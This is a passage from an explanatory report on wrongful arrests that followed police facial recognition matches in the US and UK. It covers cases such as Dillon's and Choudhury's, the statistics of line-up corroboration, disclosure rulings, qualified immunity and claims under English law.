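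Dillon originally sued the sheriff of Pinellas County too, as the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) shows. The sheriff's office runs a face search system for police across Florida, with about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photographs. The office called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false". According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office said its agreement with Jacksonville Beach requires officers to be trained before they use the system. It also said that results are never "matches", that the officer was wrong to find probable cause, and that he alone was liable.

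The amended complaint no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, and it does not specify which database Walters searched. Even so, the answer from the sheriff's office shows what the operator of a large search system expects of the police who use it.

Jacksonville Beach's written rule on the Pinellas system described results as "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to act on the agency's own "identity determination". According to the complaint, the rule did not explain how to make that determination. An officer could easily have thought a line-up was enough.

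### Why a line-up after a face search is weak corroboration

In the usual photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among those of about five "fillers", people who look similar to the suspect but whom police know to be innocent. This can work well when police suspect someone for a reason other than appearance, such as a tip about stolen goods. If the suspect is innocent, there is no reason for him to look more like the culprit than the fillers do.

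A suspect found through a face search is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit. The fillers resemble the suspect, so they usually look less like the culprit than he does. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post that the software may find someone whom many people could not tell apart from the offender, and that witnesses will naturally pick him.

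Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a witness who sees the real culprit in a line-up of six picks him 70 percent of the time. An innocent man who looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do gets picked one time in six, or about 17 percent of the time. The effect of a pick on the odds that the suspect is guilty is:

odds after the pick = odds before × (chance of picking him if guilty ÷ chance of picking him if innocent)

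Here the pick multiplies the odds that the suspect is the culprit by 70 ÷ 17, or about 4. A probability of 50 percent beforehand would rise to 81 percent.

Now suppose the innocent man is a lookalike whom the witness picks 60 percent of the time. The pick multiplies the odds by 70 ÷ 60, or about 1.2, and raises the probability only from 50 to 54 percent. The witness may be just as confident in both cases and still be wrong.

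| Innocent suspect | Chance that a witness picks him | Probability of guilt after one pick | After two independent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special resemblance to the culprit | 17% | 81% | 95% |
| Lookalike from a face search | 60% | 54% | 58% |

A second witness therefore helps much less than one might expect. The last column also overstates the strength of the police's evidence if the two witnesses have talked about the crime, because their answers are then not independent.

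The same method shows why it matters if an officer leaves out evidence. Suppose that plate readers would have recorded one of Dillon's vehicles on 70 percent of trips to the county. There was then a 30 percent chance of finding no record if he was the culprit, and a 100 percent chance if he stayed at home, so finding none would multiply the odds of guilt by 0.3. Together with the line-up pick, it would lower the probability of guilt from 50 to 26 percent. A judge who heard only about the line-up would think the evidence pointed towards Dillon, when on these numbers the evidence as a whole pointed away from him.

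The real rates depend on the witness, the lighting and how close the resemblance is. If witnesses picked the lookalike only 35 percent of the time, a pick would raise the probability that the suspect is the culprit from 50 to 67 percent. So a line-up after a face search can still add evidence, but police can't know how much in a particular case. Indiana and Detroit, which settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams over his wrongful arrest, no longer let police arrest someone based only on a match and a line-up.

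Police can make a bad line-up worse by the way they run it. In Gatlin's case, the victim was a security guard with a brain injury who told officers he remembered very little about the attack. He first put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. After a detective urged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, he chose Gatlin. A judge watched the recording in February 2024 and immediately ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification. When questioned in court, the lead detective said this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

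### Seven other wrongful arrests

In each of these cases, police arrested someone after a face search had returned the wrong person:

| Person, police force and year of arrest | What police added to the match | What they overlooked | Time held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, Woodbridge, New Jersey, 2019 | An officer's comparison of the pictures | DNA and fingerprints that pointed to another man | 10 days | Case dismissed; $300,000 settlement |
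| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis, 2021 | A line-up | The victim's lack of memory | 16 months | Charges dropped |
| Randal Reid, Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, 2022 | Nothing | He had never been to Louisiana | 6 days | Warrants withdrawn; $200,000 settlement |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | A line-up | She was eight months pregnant | About 11 hours | Case dismissed |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | A line-up | He was 8 inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect | About two days | Case dismissed |
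| Angela Lipps, Fargo, North Dakota, 2025 | A detective's comparison of the pictures | She lived in Tennessee | More than five months | Case dismissed |
| Jalil Richardson, Jacksonville, 2026 | A line-up | Time cards showed him at work 400 miles away | 86 days | Charges dropped |

Some reports give Lipps's detention as 108 days and others as more than five months, apparently because they count different periods. US Marshals arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025, and she spent 108 days in jail there before officers took her to North Dakota. The longer figure also includes her time in custody in North Dakota, which ended just before Christmas. Gatlin's 16 months include time he was jailed for cutting off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

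Richardson's case involved the same sheriff's office as Dillon's. A man had bought a stolen car from someone he met in a Jacksonville car park, and a face search returned Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, as an "85 percent match". Police there held him for 33 days, and he then spent another 53 days in jail in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer produced his timesheets, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*. He lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

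The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that facial recognition had been the deciding factor. But Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* found only one other investigative step, a line-up that police showed to the buyer and his brother.

Police should take particular care with arrests across state lines. Someone who lives hundreds of miles from the crime can often prove their innocence with work or phone records, but may spend weeks in jail awaiting transfer before anyone checks those records. Richardson, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams each spent about three months or longer in custody. When a suspect lives in another state, the investigator should find out whether they traveled to the scene, since the address alone does not clear them.

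As with watchlist entries, one agency's mistake can spread to another. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Baton Rouge detective took Reid's name from the Jefferson Parish investigation and used it to get a second warrant for a similar theft. The first warrant had attributed the identification only to "a credible source".

### How often police arrest without corroboration

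The best evidence on how widespread this is comes from a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025. Its reporters used contracts, news reports and records requests to identify 75 police departments with facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which the technology had led to arrests. Seventeen of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match, leaving 23.

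Fifteen of these 23 departments, or 65 percent, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. These departments were in 12 states, and most had rules requiring corroboration. In one police report, an uncorroborated result was described as a "100% match". The reporters counted neither an officer's own comparison of the faces nor a witness's identification based only on a photograph of the candidate as independent evidence.

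The 65 percent is a share of departments, and the share of arrests could be much higher or lower, because a department that made one such arrest in 100 counts the same as one that made 50. If the 17 departments with thin records are included, the share among the 40 could be anywhere from 38 percent, if none of the 17 had made such an arrest, to 80 percent, if all of them had. The 35 departments that shared no records may be better or worse.

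An arrest made without corroboration may still be of the right person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were still open when the article appeared. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use their judgement in identifying suspects. Several other departments denied arresting people on the basis of a facial-recognition match alone, but would not provide documents to support this.

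The Florence prosecutor's answer is less convincing because people are not good at picking the right face from a candidate list. In the Australian tests, even specialist examiners gave the wrong answer for about three lists in ten, and most detectives have far less practice. An officer who is usually right will still sometimes pick the wrong person, and without other evidence nobody will notice the mistake before that person is arrested.

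### What 15 known cases can show

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 people whom police in ten US states are publicly known to have wrongly arrested because of a false face match. Vernau and the man whose Facebook pictures a sex offender used would bring the total to 17, but the list leaves them out because the software recognised both correctly.

The list shows that wrong matches lead to arrests in many places and under different local rules. It also shows which checks police skipped. According to the complaint, in more than half of the 15 cases a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up after the search.

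The 15 known wrongful arrests cannot show how often a face search leads to one, because nobody knows how many searches US police run or how many arrests follow. Suppose police had made 20,000 arrests after face matches since 2019. If those 15 were the only wrongful ones, the rate would be about one in 1,300. But if only one wrongful arrest in 20 became public, there would have been 300, or about one in 67.

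Many wrongful arrests probably stay hidden. Few departments keep records of their facial-recognition searches, and only seven states have laws that explicitly require the authorities to disclose them, according to The Washington Post. People who don't know that police used facial recognition have no reason to blame it for their arrest. An innocent person with a weak alibi may also plead guilty to get out of jail, and would then never appear on a list of wrongful arrests.

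People who were in another state or heavily pregnant at the time of a crime can prove their innocence more easily than someone who was home alone two streets away. The most obvious mistakes are therefore the most likely to come to light, so the known cases may make police look more careless than they usually are. The known cases probably also leave out errors that even a careful investigator would have struggled to detect.

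The list also shows no clear trend. It has one to three arrests for each year from 2019 to 2026. But the counts for recent years are probably incomplete, because cases can take a long time to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became known only in April 2026.

Seven of the eight people in The Washington Post's earlier count were Black. Biased software is one possible cause, as with the false alerts in London, but eight cases are too few to separate its effect from those of other causes.

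### The police case for face searches

Police value face searches because a search can produce a name when an investigation has no other leads. A victim attacked by a stranger may have only a video, and without a search the case may end there. Federal investigators used facial recognition to identify people who took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They then gathered phone locations, social media posts and other evidence, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. In New Orleans, facial recognition on a privately run camera network identified one of ten men who had escaped from the local jail, and police recaptured him.

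Both examples are good arguments for using the software to find leads, but neither supports arresting someone on only a match and a line-up. The Capitol investigators worked in the order that O'Connell allegedly did not, and they still obtained convictions. Police can confirm an escaped prisoner's identity with fingerprints within minutes of the arrest.

Police can also point out that older methods go wrong. Mistaken witnesses contributed to 986 convictions in the United States that have ended in exoneration since 1989, more than a quarter of the total in the National Registry of Exonerations. A face search may be no worse than a witness who describes a stranger from memory. But when police use a witness to confirm a face search, the witness tends to be wrong when the search is wrong, as the line-up calculation shows.

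A strict rule against arresting someone on only a facial-recognition match and the police's own comparison is hardest to defend when there is no other evidence. A thief may pay in cash, carry no phone and leave no fingerprints, leaving police with only the video. Under the rule, some real offenders will go free. Supporters reply that police can keep investigating, for instance by looking for the same person on other cameras. This won't always work, and nobody knows how many offenders would go free, since no independent study has measured the software's accuracy on the blurred pictures that police often use.

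Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks facial recognition is too dangerous for police to use at all. Dillon told Action News Jax that he accepts it as a tool, but that it does not replace police work and that a few simple steps would have prevented his arrest.

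## Establishing who answers for a wrong alert

When police skip these steps and arrest the wrong person, somebody should have to explain why. The arrest of the software engineer Alvi Choudhury in Britain shows how hard it can be to get a full explanation, even when nobody disputes that police had the wrong man.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026, Hampshire officers arrested Choudhury while he was working at his parents' home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, where he says he had never been. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. The officers still took him into custody and held him for nearly ten hours. He says the Thames Valley officers who came to interview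 him told him they knew he wasn't the suspect once they had compared his picture with the footage.

Choudhury learned only after he complained that his name had come from a face search. Thames Valley Police wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". In public, the force apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, and said it rested on the officers' "own visual assessment" of the pictures. An officer told him there was no need to raise the case as "wider organisational learning", because the use of facial recognition "is already subject to review at a strategic level".

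The force's two explanations can both be true, because the software may have returned the wrong man and the officers may then have misjudged the likeness. But a general review of facial recognition is unlikely to examine why these officers saw a likeness, or why nobody checked Choudhury's meetings before the arrest. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Gould says officers ignored other warnings, such as Choudhury's lack of convictions and the age of his photograph, which was more than four years old.

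Thames Valley Police gave a much better explanation of an earlier wrongful arrest that did not involve facial recognition. In *Organisational Learning*, Gould (2025) describes a client he calls Bikram, who had the same name as a man suspected of sexual assault. An intelligence officer ran a credit check to compare their dates of birth and reported a match, although the check showed that the dates differed. Staffordshire officers then arrested Bikram in April 2024, and police held him for over 15 hours despite seeing his driving licence. Thames Valley first blamed Staffordshire, but later admitted that a correct report would probably have prevented the arrest and accepted that it needed "organisational learning". Unlike Choudhury, Bikram found out which check had failed. Gould represents both men, and two cases don't establish a pattern.

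### What each party can say in its defence

Several organisations and officers had a part in Choudhury's arrest, and most have not given their side in public. The table sets out a defence that each could offer, and a question that would test it:

| Party | Possible defence | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, the supplier | The software only ranks faces, and police choose the threshold | What did the company tell its customers about errors for different groups? |
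| Home Office | It tells police to treat matches as intelligence, and is replacing the software | Why did it let police keep using the old software after tests showed bias? |
| Police chiefs | A stricter threshold would miss real offenders | Which threshold applied to this search, and why? |
| Analyst who ran the search | The result was only a possible match | What were Choudhury's rank and score, and did the report mention the age of his photograph? |
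| Thames Valley investigator | A trained operator had found the match, and the faces looked alike | What evidence apart from the pictures linked him to the burglary? |
| Hampshire arresting officer | Another force asked for the arrest and held the evidence | What did the request say, and why was an arrest necessary? |
| Hampshire custody officer | The arresting officer gave grounds for detention | Did anyone look at the suspect's picture or at Choudhury's alibi? |

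Some of these defences contradict each other, since the analyst and the investigator may each have relied on the other to catch mistakes. The force's written procedure should show whose job that was. If it doesn't, whoever approved the procedure also bears some responsibility.

English law also requires an inspector who is not involved in the investigation to review a suspect's detention within six hours of its authorisation. Choudhury was in custody for nearly ten hours, so a review should normally have taken place while he was waiting for the Thames Valley officers. His lawyer can ask for the record, which should show what the inspector knew about the match and the alibi.

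### The argument for an accountability gap

Some scholars think that errors like this one can leave nobody who fairly deserves the blame. Applied to a face search, the argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a wrong output only if they could have foreseen the error and prevented it.
2. The people who made, bought and configured the software could not have foreseen that it would return Choudhury.
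3. The officers who reviewed the match could not reliably have recognised the error.
4. Therefore either nobody deserves the blame, or it falls on someone who had little control over what happened.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued for the first two premises in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He claimed that neither the manufacturer nor the user can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning while people use it, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned. Society must then either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

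This argument is weaker for a face search, because police and suppliers can test the software before anyone relies on it. They could predict that it would return some innocent people, even if they couldn't predict that Choudhury would be one of them. A company that knows one in 1,000 of its ladders will break can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which one. Police chiefs had also known since September 2024 that the errors disproportionately affected Asian and Black people.

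The best source for the third premise is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect. In his view, the policies make flawed tools look safe and let agencies blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

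The experiments on face matching support Green's doubts about reviewers. But in Choudhury's case, an officer could also have checked a work calendar, which takes no skill at comparing faces, so the third premise fails here. That premise is more convincing for a suspect who spent the day at home alone and looks very like the burglar.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who take the blame for automated systems they barely control. She compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology and the organisation behind it instead of the people inside. One of her examples is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Much of the criticism afterwards concerned the pilots' mistakes, although automation had given them little practice in flying by hand.

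Thames Valley's statement about its officers' "own visual assessment" partly fits this description, because it gives their judgement as the reason for the arrest and plays down the software's role. But there is no public sign that any of those officers faced consequences, so nobody seems to have taken the blame. In Bikram's case, the force singled out the intelligence officer, describing her as "very young in service". But she had the correct date of birth in front of her and could have reported it, so she was not a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

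### The reply that police are already responsible

One reply is that this argument confuses moral blame with legal responsibility. In England and Wales, a chief constable is liable for the wrongful acts of officers on duty, and the police must justify any detention that someone challenges in court. A judge doesn't have to decide whether the supplier, the analyst or the investigator was most at fault. On this view, the law already establishes who must answer, and the problem is that too few people enforce it. Some never learn about the search, some can't afford a lawyer, and some settle before a judge rules.

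The reply holds for most of the known wrongful arrests, in which police ignored evidence that was easy to obtain. But it assumes that arresting the wrong person is unlawful, which is not always true, because the law requires so little evidence for suspicion. If a court accepted the match and the visual comparison as reasonable grounds, and the arrest as necessary, Choudhury could lose his claim for false imprisonment even though he is innocent. Enforcing the rules better would not help him, because the officers would have followed them.

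Compensation may also leave the error unexplained. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an explanation, a judgement and a consequence, and a force that settles out of court can avoid the first two. The human rights group Liberty (2026) responded to Choudhury's arrest by calling for independent oversight, saying police "cannot be left to mark their own homework".

Green argues that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to justify using it and show that its staff can provide the oversight it promises. This requirement would make the people who choose the software answer for it, without relying on a victim to sue. It would not compensate anyone for a wrongful arrest, so it could supplement legal liability but not replace it.

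### Searches that defendants never hear about

People can challenge a face search only if they know about it. For The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), reporters asked more than 100 US police departments for records. Thirty provided arrest reports or warrants, covering over 1,000 investigations. The reporters compared these with court records and contacted defendants or their lawyers, most of whom did not know police had used the technology.

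Officers often used vague language in public reports. In Pflugerville, Texas, police wrote that they had found a suspect "by utilization of investigative databases". In Coral Springs, Florida, each search result came with the instruction "Please do not document this investigative lead". The department said it would disclose the source if someone asked in a criminal case, but a defendant who doesn't know about the search is unlikely to ask.

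In Miami, searches over four years led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about one in 16 of the people arrested, or roughly 12, learned that the technology had been used. The number may be higher, because the reporters could not contact everyone. Miami police also said officers had sometimes used the software only to find the social media accounts of suspects they already knew.

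Miami's police had not told prosecutors about most of the searches, so prosecutors could not have disclosed them to most defendants. Katherine Fernandez Rundle, the state attorney, said her office had been unaware of the vast majority. After the newspaper's enquiries, the police and prosecutors announced clearer disclosure rules. But the state attorney's office would not commit to reviewing the 186 earlier cases, so someone who pleaded guilty in one of them may still not know about the search.

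Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. Courts disagree about whether this duty covers face searches. Pflugerville's spokeswoman argued that detectives use many databases and don't list each one in a report. That is reasonable for a database that confirms a suspect's address, but a face search may be the only reason police suspect someone, and the other candidates it returns may include the real offender.

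The leading cases on disclosure come from New Jersey. Police there charged Francisco Arteaga with a 2019 armed robbery after New York police ran a face search for them. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), an appeals court ruled that he was entitled to details of the search. His lawyers had asked for the software's error rate, the full candidate list and the qualifications of the person who picked him from it.

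Arteaga never got this information, because the New York police refused to provide it. Prosecutors reduced the charges, and he pleaded guilty to second-degree robbery after four years in jail awaiting trial. He maintains his innocence and says he took the deal to get back to his children. A right to disclosure is of limited use to a defendant who is in jail while lawyers argue about records that another agency holds.

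New Jersey's Supreme Court went further in June 2026 in *State v. Miles*, a murder case. According to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026), police had run two face searches. One ranked Tybear Miles eighth out of ten, and the other returned five different pictures of him in the top five places. A defence lawyer who saw only the second list would think the match was much stronger than one who saw both.

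The court ordered prosecutors to disclose the original photograph, the name and maker of the software, and any public information about its error rates. They don't have to hand over the source code unless the defence can justify a further request. This seems a sensible limit for most cases, because a lawyer will usually learn more from the probe image and the candidate list than from the code. Maryland, Montana and Washington require police to disclose face searches before trial, but most other states have little guidance.

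Disclosure rules for trials don't help people like Choudhury, whom police release without charge. In England and Wales, a lawyer can ask at the police station for the material needed to challenge the detention, which can settle a case quickly. South Wales Police had held one man for about 13 hours when his solicitor asked to see the picture of the suspect. She saw at once that it showed someone else, and the police agreed.

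### The Cleveland murder case

In Cleveland, Ohio, a judge threw out the main evidence in a murder case because of how a detective had described a face search. On 14 February 2024, street cameras recorded one man shooting another, who later died at home. Six days later, detectives saw someone leave a nearby building and go to a shop. The person's clothing, build and walk were similar to the shooter's. The detectives sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which searched them with Clearview AI, a tool that holds billions of photographs from websites.

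According to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. The police learned that he was on parole and living in Apartment 1 of the building they were watching. The centre described him in its email as a "likely match", and warned in its report that the results were only leads and not for use in any court filing.

When the detective applied for a warrant to search the apartment, he wrote that police had "received an identification" through the centre. He did not mention facial recognition, the warning or the photographs of other people. Officers searched the apartment and found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit. The gunman in the video had worn dark Adidas clothes.

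In January 2025, the trial judge ruled that prosecutors could not use this evidence, and compared the intelligence centre to an anonymous informant. Prosecutors appealed, saying the ruling had destroyed "any reasonable possibility" of effectively prosecuting the case. A police spokesperson told The Record that the centre, not the police, had decided to use facial recognition, but the detective chose how to describe the result in his application.

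The appeals court reversed the ruling on 25 September 2025 but did not decide that the search was lawful. Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, explained that the trial judge had not made necessary findings on whether the detective misled the court knowingly or recklessly, or whether the rest of the application was enough for a warrant. The judge also had not considered whether the detective had presented a significant inference as a fact.

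The case went back to the trial court, which excluded the evidence again, and the state appealed a second time. That appeal was pending in April 2026, when civil liberties groups filed the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) in support of Tolbert. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* later reported that the evidence was still excluded.

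Prosecutors argue that the police did not need the match, because they had seen the suspect use a front door that leads only into Apartment 1. The ACLU replies that the warrant application did not say where the door led, and that the building contains several apartments. Without the supposed identification, the judge had no reason to pick Apartment 1.

The ACLU's argument is stronger, since a judge can only assess what the application contains. But the prosecutors' point also suggests that the judge might well have signed the warrant even if the detective had honestly described the match as a lead and explained where the door led.

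A prosecution can continue without a face match if other evidence supports the charge. In September 2024, a Minnesota judge excluded a face match from the case against Gerald Archambault, whom prosecutors accused of stealing a television from a clinic. An analyst had searched with Cognitec's FaceVACS software and compared 20 photographs by eye, but had not kept the results. The judge found that the software and the analyst's process did not produce reliable results. He let the case continue because police also had an independent tip naming Archambault.

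### When courts accept evidence from a bad record

American courts sometimes exclude evidence from unlawful searches to deter the police from making them. But the evidence may be admissible if the officers relied in good faith on a mistaken record.

In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), a computer in a Phoenix patrol car still showed a warrant that a court had cancelled 17 days earlier. Officers arrested Isaac Evans and found marijuana. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence on the assumption that a court clerk had made the mistake, since excluding it would do little to deter clerks from making such mistakes.

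*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this to mistakes by the police themselves. An Alabama officer arrested Bennie Herring on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn five months earlier, and found drugs and a pistol. The court allowed the evidence, by five votes to four, because the failure to update the record was an isolated act of negligence. Evidence could still be excluded when police misconduct is deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent, or in some circumstances when careless mistakes keep recurring.

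Courts will therefore rarely exclude evidence because of a single outdated watchlist entry. A defence lawyer has a better chance with an audit showing that a department knew that, say, 300 of its 5,000 warrant entries were out of date and did nothing. If nobody audits the list, each error can look isolated.

A wrong face match raises the question of whether the police reasonably believed they had the right person. In *Hill v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of the wrong man because officers had probable cause to arrest someone else and reasonably mistook him for that person. A prosecutor could rely on this ruling more easily if officers had checked the match carefully than if they had ignored an alibi.

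None of these rules does much for an innocent person who had nothing illegal to find. That person has to sue.

### Suing an American officer or city

People can sue a police officer in federal court for violating their constitutional rights. But under qualified immunity, the officer doesn't have to pay damages unless the right was clearly established at the time. This normally requires earlier rulings that would have made it clear to any reasonable officer that the conduct was unlawful.

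A Denver case that did not involve facial recognition shows how hard it is to establish who answers for a police error. Trevor Puller and DeAndre Hutchinson spent weeks in jail on attempted murder charges after police misread a surveillance video of a shooting in which the two men were the targets. Atlanta Black Star's *‘I Didn’t Do It!’* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled against them in April 2026. The judges called the video ambiguous but found no earlier ruling that clearly forbade an arrest based on ambiguous video.

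Courts can also grant immunity without deciding whether the officer broke the law. If they do this repeatedly, the law on a new technology may stay unclear, and the next officer can claim immunity for that reason.

The strongest ruling so far against this defence in a facial recognition case came in November 2026. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He denied the detective immunity at this stage.

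At this point in a lawsuit, a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so the detective may still win if he can show he had other evidence. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, although plaintiffs elsewhere are likely to cite it. It may not help people like Dillon, whom police arrested after a match and a line-up, because a court could count the witness's choice as corroboration. Law360's *Mich. Judge Tosses Exonerated Man's Civil Rights Suit* (2026) describes a case in which a witness first picked someone else from a photo line-up. The judge in that case found the line-up fair and held that no earlier ruling clearly forbade what the detective had done.

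Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but they aren't automatically liable for their officers' violations. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count as such a policy if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, which a plaintiff usually has to prove with a pattern of similar violations. Jason Killinger must meet the same test in his claim against Reno.

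Together these rules can leave a victim without a remedy. Suppose a department's written policy says that a match is only a lead, but a detective ignores the policy and arrests someone. The city can argue that its policy was sound and the detective broke it. The detective can argue that no court had clearly banned such an arrest, and that breaking a department's policy doesn't by itself violate the Constitution. Both defences may succeed even if the arrest was unconstitutional. To defeat the city's defence, the victim would need evidence that officers often ignored the policy and that their superiors knew. Secrecy about face searches makes this evidence hard to find.

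### Choudhury's claims under English law

British police have no equivalent of qualified immunity. Choudhury's barrister is preparing four claims against Thames Valley Police, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Gould also holds Hampshire Police responsible.

To defend a claim of **false imprisonment**, the police must show that they had grounds to suspect Choudhury and to believe that arresting him was necessary. Necessity may be harder to prove. Choudhury had a job and a fixed address, so officers could perhaps have invited him to a voluntary interview. The police might answer that they needed to search for stolen goods before he could hide them.

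Data protection law requires police to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and, as far as possible, to distinguish facts from personal assessments. If Thames Valley Police's request described Choudhury as the burglar when the force had only a possible match, it may have broken this rule. He can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Choudhury could argue that police had no good reason to keep his photograph for years after an arrest that led to no charge. Courts award damages under the Human Rights Act only when other remedies are not enough.

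**Equality law.** Choudhury can claim direct discrimination if officers treated him worse because he is Asian. He suspects they saw only "a brown person with curly hair", which the force denies. Indirect discrimination may be easier to prove because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking. He would have to show that the search settings put Asian people, including him, at a disadvantage that the police can't justify. The published error rates support this claim, as does the force's letter, though it says only that bias "may" have caused the arrest.

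Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, relied on the last three areas of law when he challenged live facial recognition in Cardiff (University of Essex, 2020). He won in the Court of Appeal, partly because South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased. The duty to consider equality applies to public bodies in general, so a force can't assume that a supplier's product is fair.

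A claim for false imprisonment normally has to start within six years, a human rights claim within one year and a discrimination claim within six months. Courts can extend the two shorter deadlines, but a person who learns of a facial-recognition search a year after an arrest may already be too late to bring the claims that deal most directly with bias.

### What victims received and what changed

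Few of the known facial recognition claims have ended in a court judgment on the arrest. The table compares four settlements with two British payments for wrongful arrests that did not involve the technology:

| Case | Payment | Time held | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | $300,000 | More than 30 hours | New limits on arrests after face searches |
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | $300,000 | 10 days | None reported |
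| Randal Reid, Louisiana | $200,000 | 6 days | None reported |
| Man arrested by South Wales Police | Undisclosed | About 13 hours | Apology |
| Bikram, Thames Valley (no face search) | £10,000 | More than 15 hours | Promise of "organisational learning" |
| Uyioghosa Aigbe, South Wales (no face search) | £4,000 | 5 hours | Force admitted its mistake |

The American payments weren't proportional to the time people spent in custody. Williams received about $10,000 for each hour and Reid about $1,400. Evidence of police misconduct, the effect on the victim's life and the cost of a trial influence what a city will offer.

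The South Wales case is the closest British precedent for Choudhury's. The man's barristers describe it in One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*. A person who had reported a stalker gave police a picture, and the facial-recognition operator chose the man, who was 32nd on the candidate list with a score of 37.3 percent. The barristers say a reasonable score would have been 70 percent. The figure was most likely a similarity score, though they call it a "probability score".

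Officers searched the man's home and car, copied data from his devices and had immigration officials check his records, although he is British. He claimed extra damages for the racial aspects of the arrest and for the force's failure to follow its own facial recognition policy. In late November 2025, South Wales Police accepted his offer to settle. The force apologised, saying its service "was not acceptable", but the reports mention no change in how its operators choose candidates.

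English courts award fairly low damages for short detentions. In 1997 the Court of Appeal suggested about £500 for the first hour and £3,000 for a full day, with more for humiliating treatment. Judges have since raised these figures for inflation. A payment of £10,000 matters to the recipient but is a tiny expense for a force that spends hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

The officers involved rarely pay anything themselves. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found that officers in large US departments paid about 0.02 percent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases. Taxpayers or insurers covered the rest. This protects officers from financial ruin and makes victims more likely to be paid, but a settlement then has little effect on the people who made the mistake unless the department disciplines or retrains them.

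Settlements tend to change police practice only if the claimant insists on it, as Williams did in Detroit, according to Fortune (2024).

Court judgments can have a wider effect even without damages. According to Wilding, British forces stopped using live facial recognition for nearly two years after Bridges won his case. But police and ministers can be slow to act on a ruling, as they were after the High Court's 2012 decision on custody photographs.

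Two solicitors told Wilding they were working on other wrongful arrest claims involving facial recognition. If one of these claims or Choudhury's reaches judgment, a British court may have to decide whether a match and an officer's visual comparison are enough for an arrest. Police can avoid such a ruling by offering to settle, because a claimant who refuses a reasonable offer may have to pay legal costs, and few can afford that risk.

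A successful claim can also help someone clear their record. Gould says it is a strong basis for asking police to delete the photograph, fingerprints and DNA taken in a wrongful arrest. Police took a new photograph of Choudhury in January, and he fears it will lead to more false matches. He also sometimes needs security clearance for government work and has to answer questions about past arrests, so deletion could matter to him as much as the money.

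## Rules on what police may do with a match or a score

Rules on how officers use a match or a score can prevent a wrongful arrest, while damages compensate a few people afterward. Lawmakers, courts and police forces have tried four kinds of rule: requiring corroboration, requiring a person to review the match or score, limiting officers' discretion over where they search and for whom, and banning some uses. Each kind depends on somebody checking that officers follow it.

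### Corroboration: the Detroit settlement

In most of the known wrongful arrests, officers acted on a match without looking for independent evidence. Corroboration rules are meant to prevent this, and Detroit has one of the strictest.

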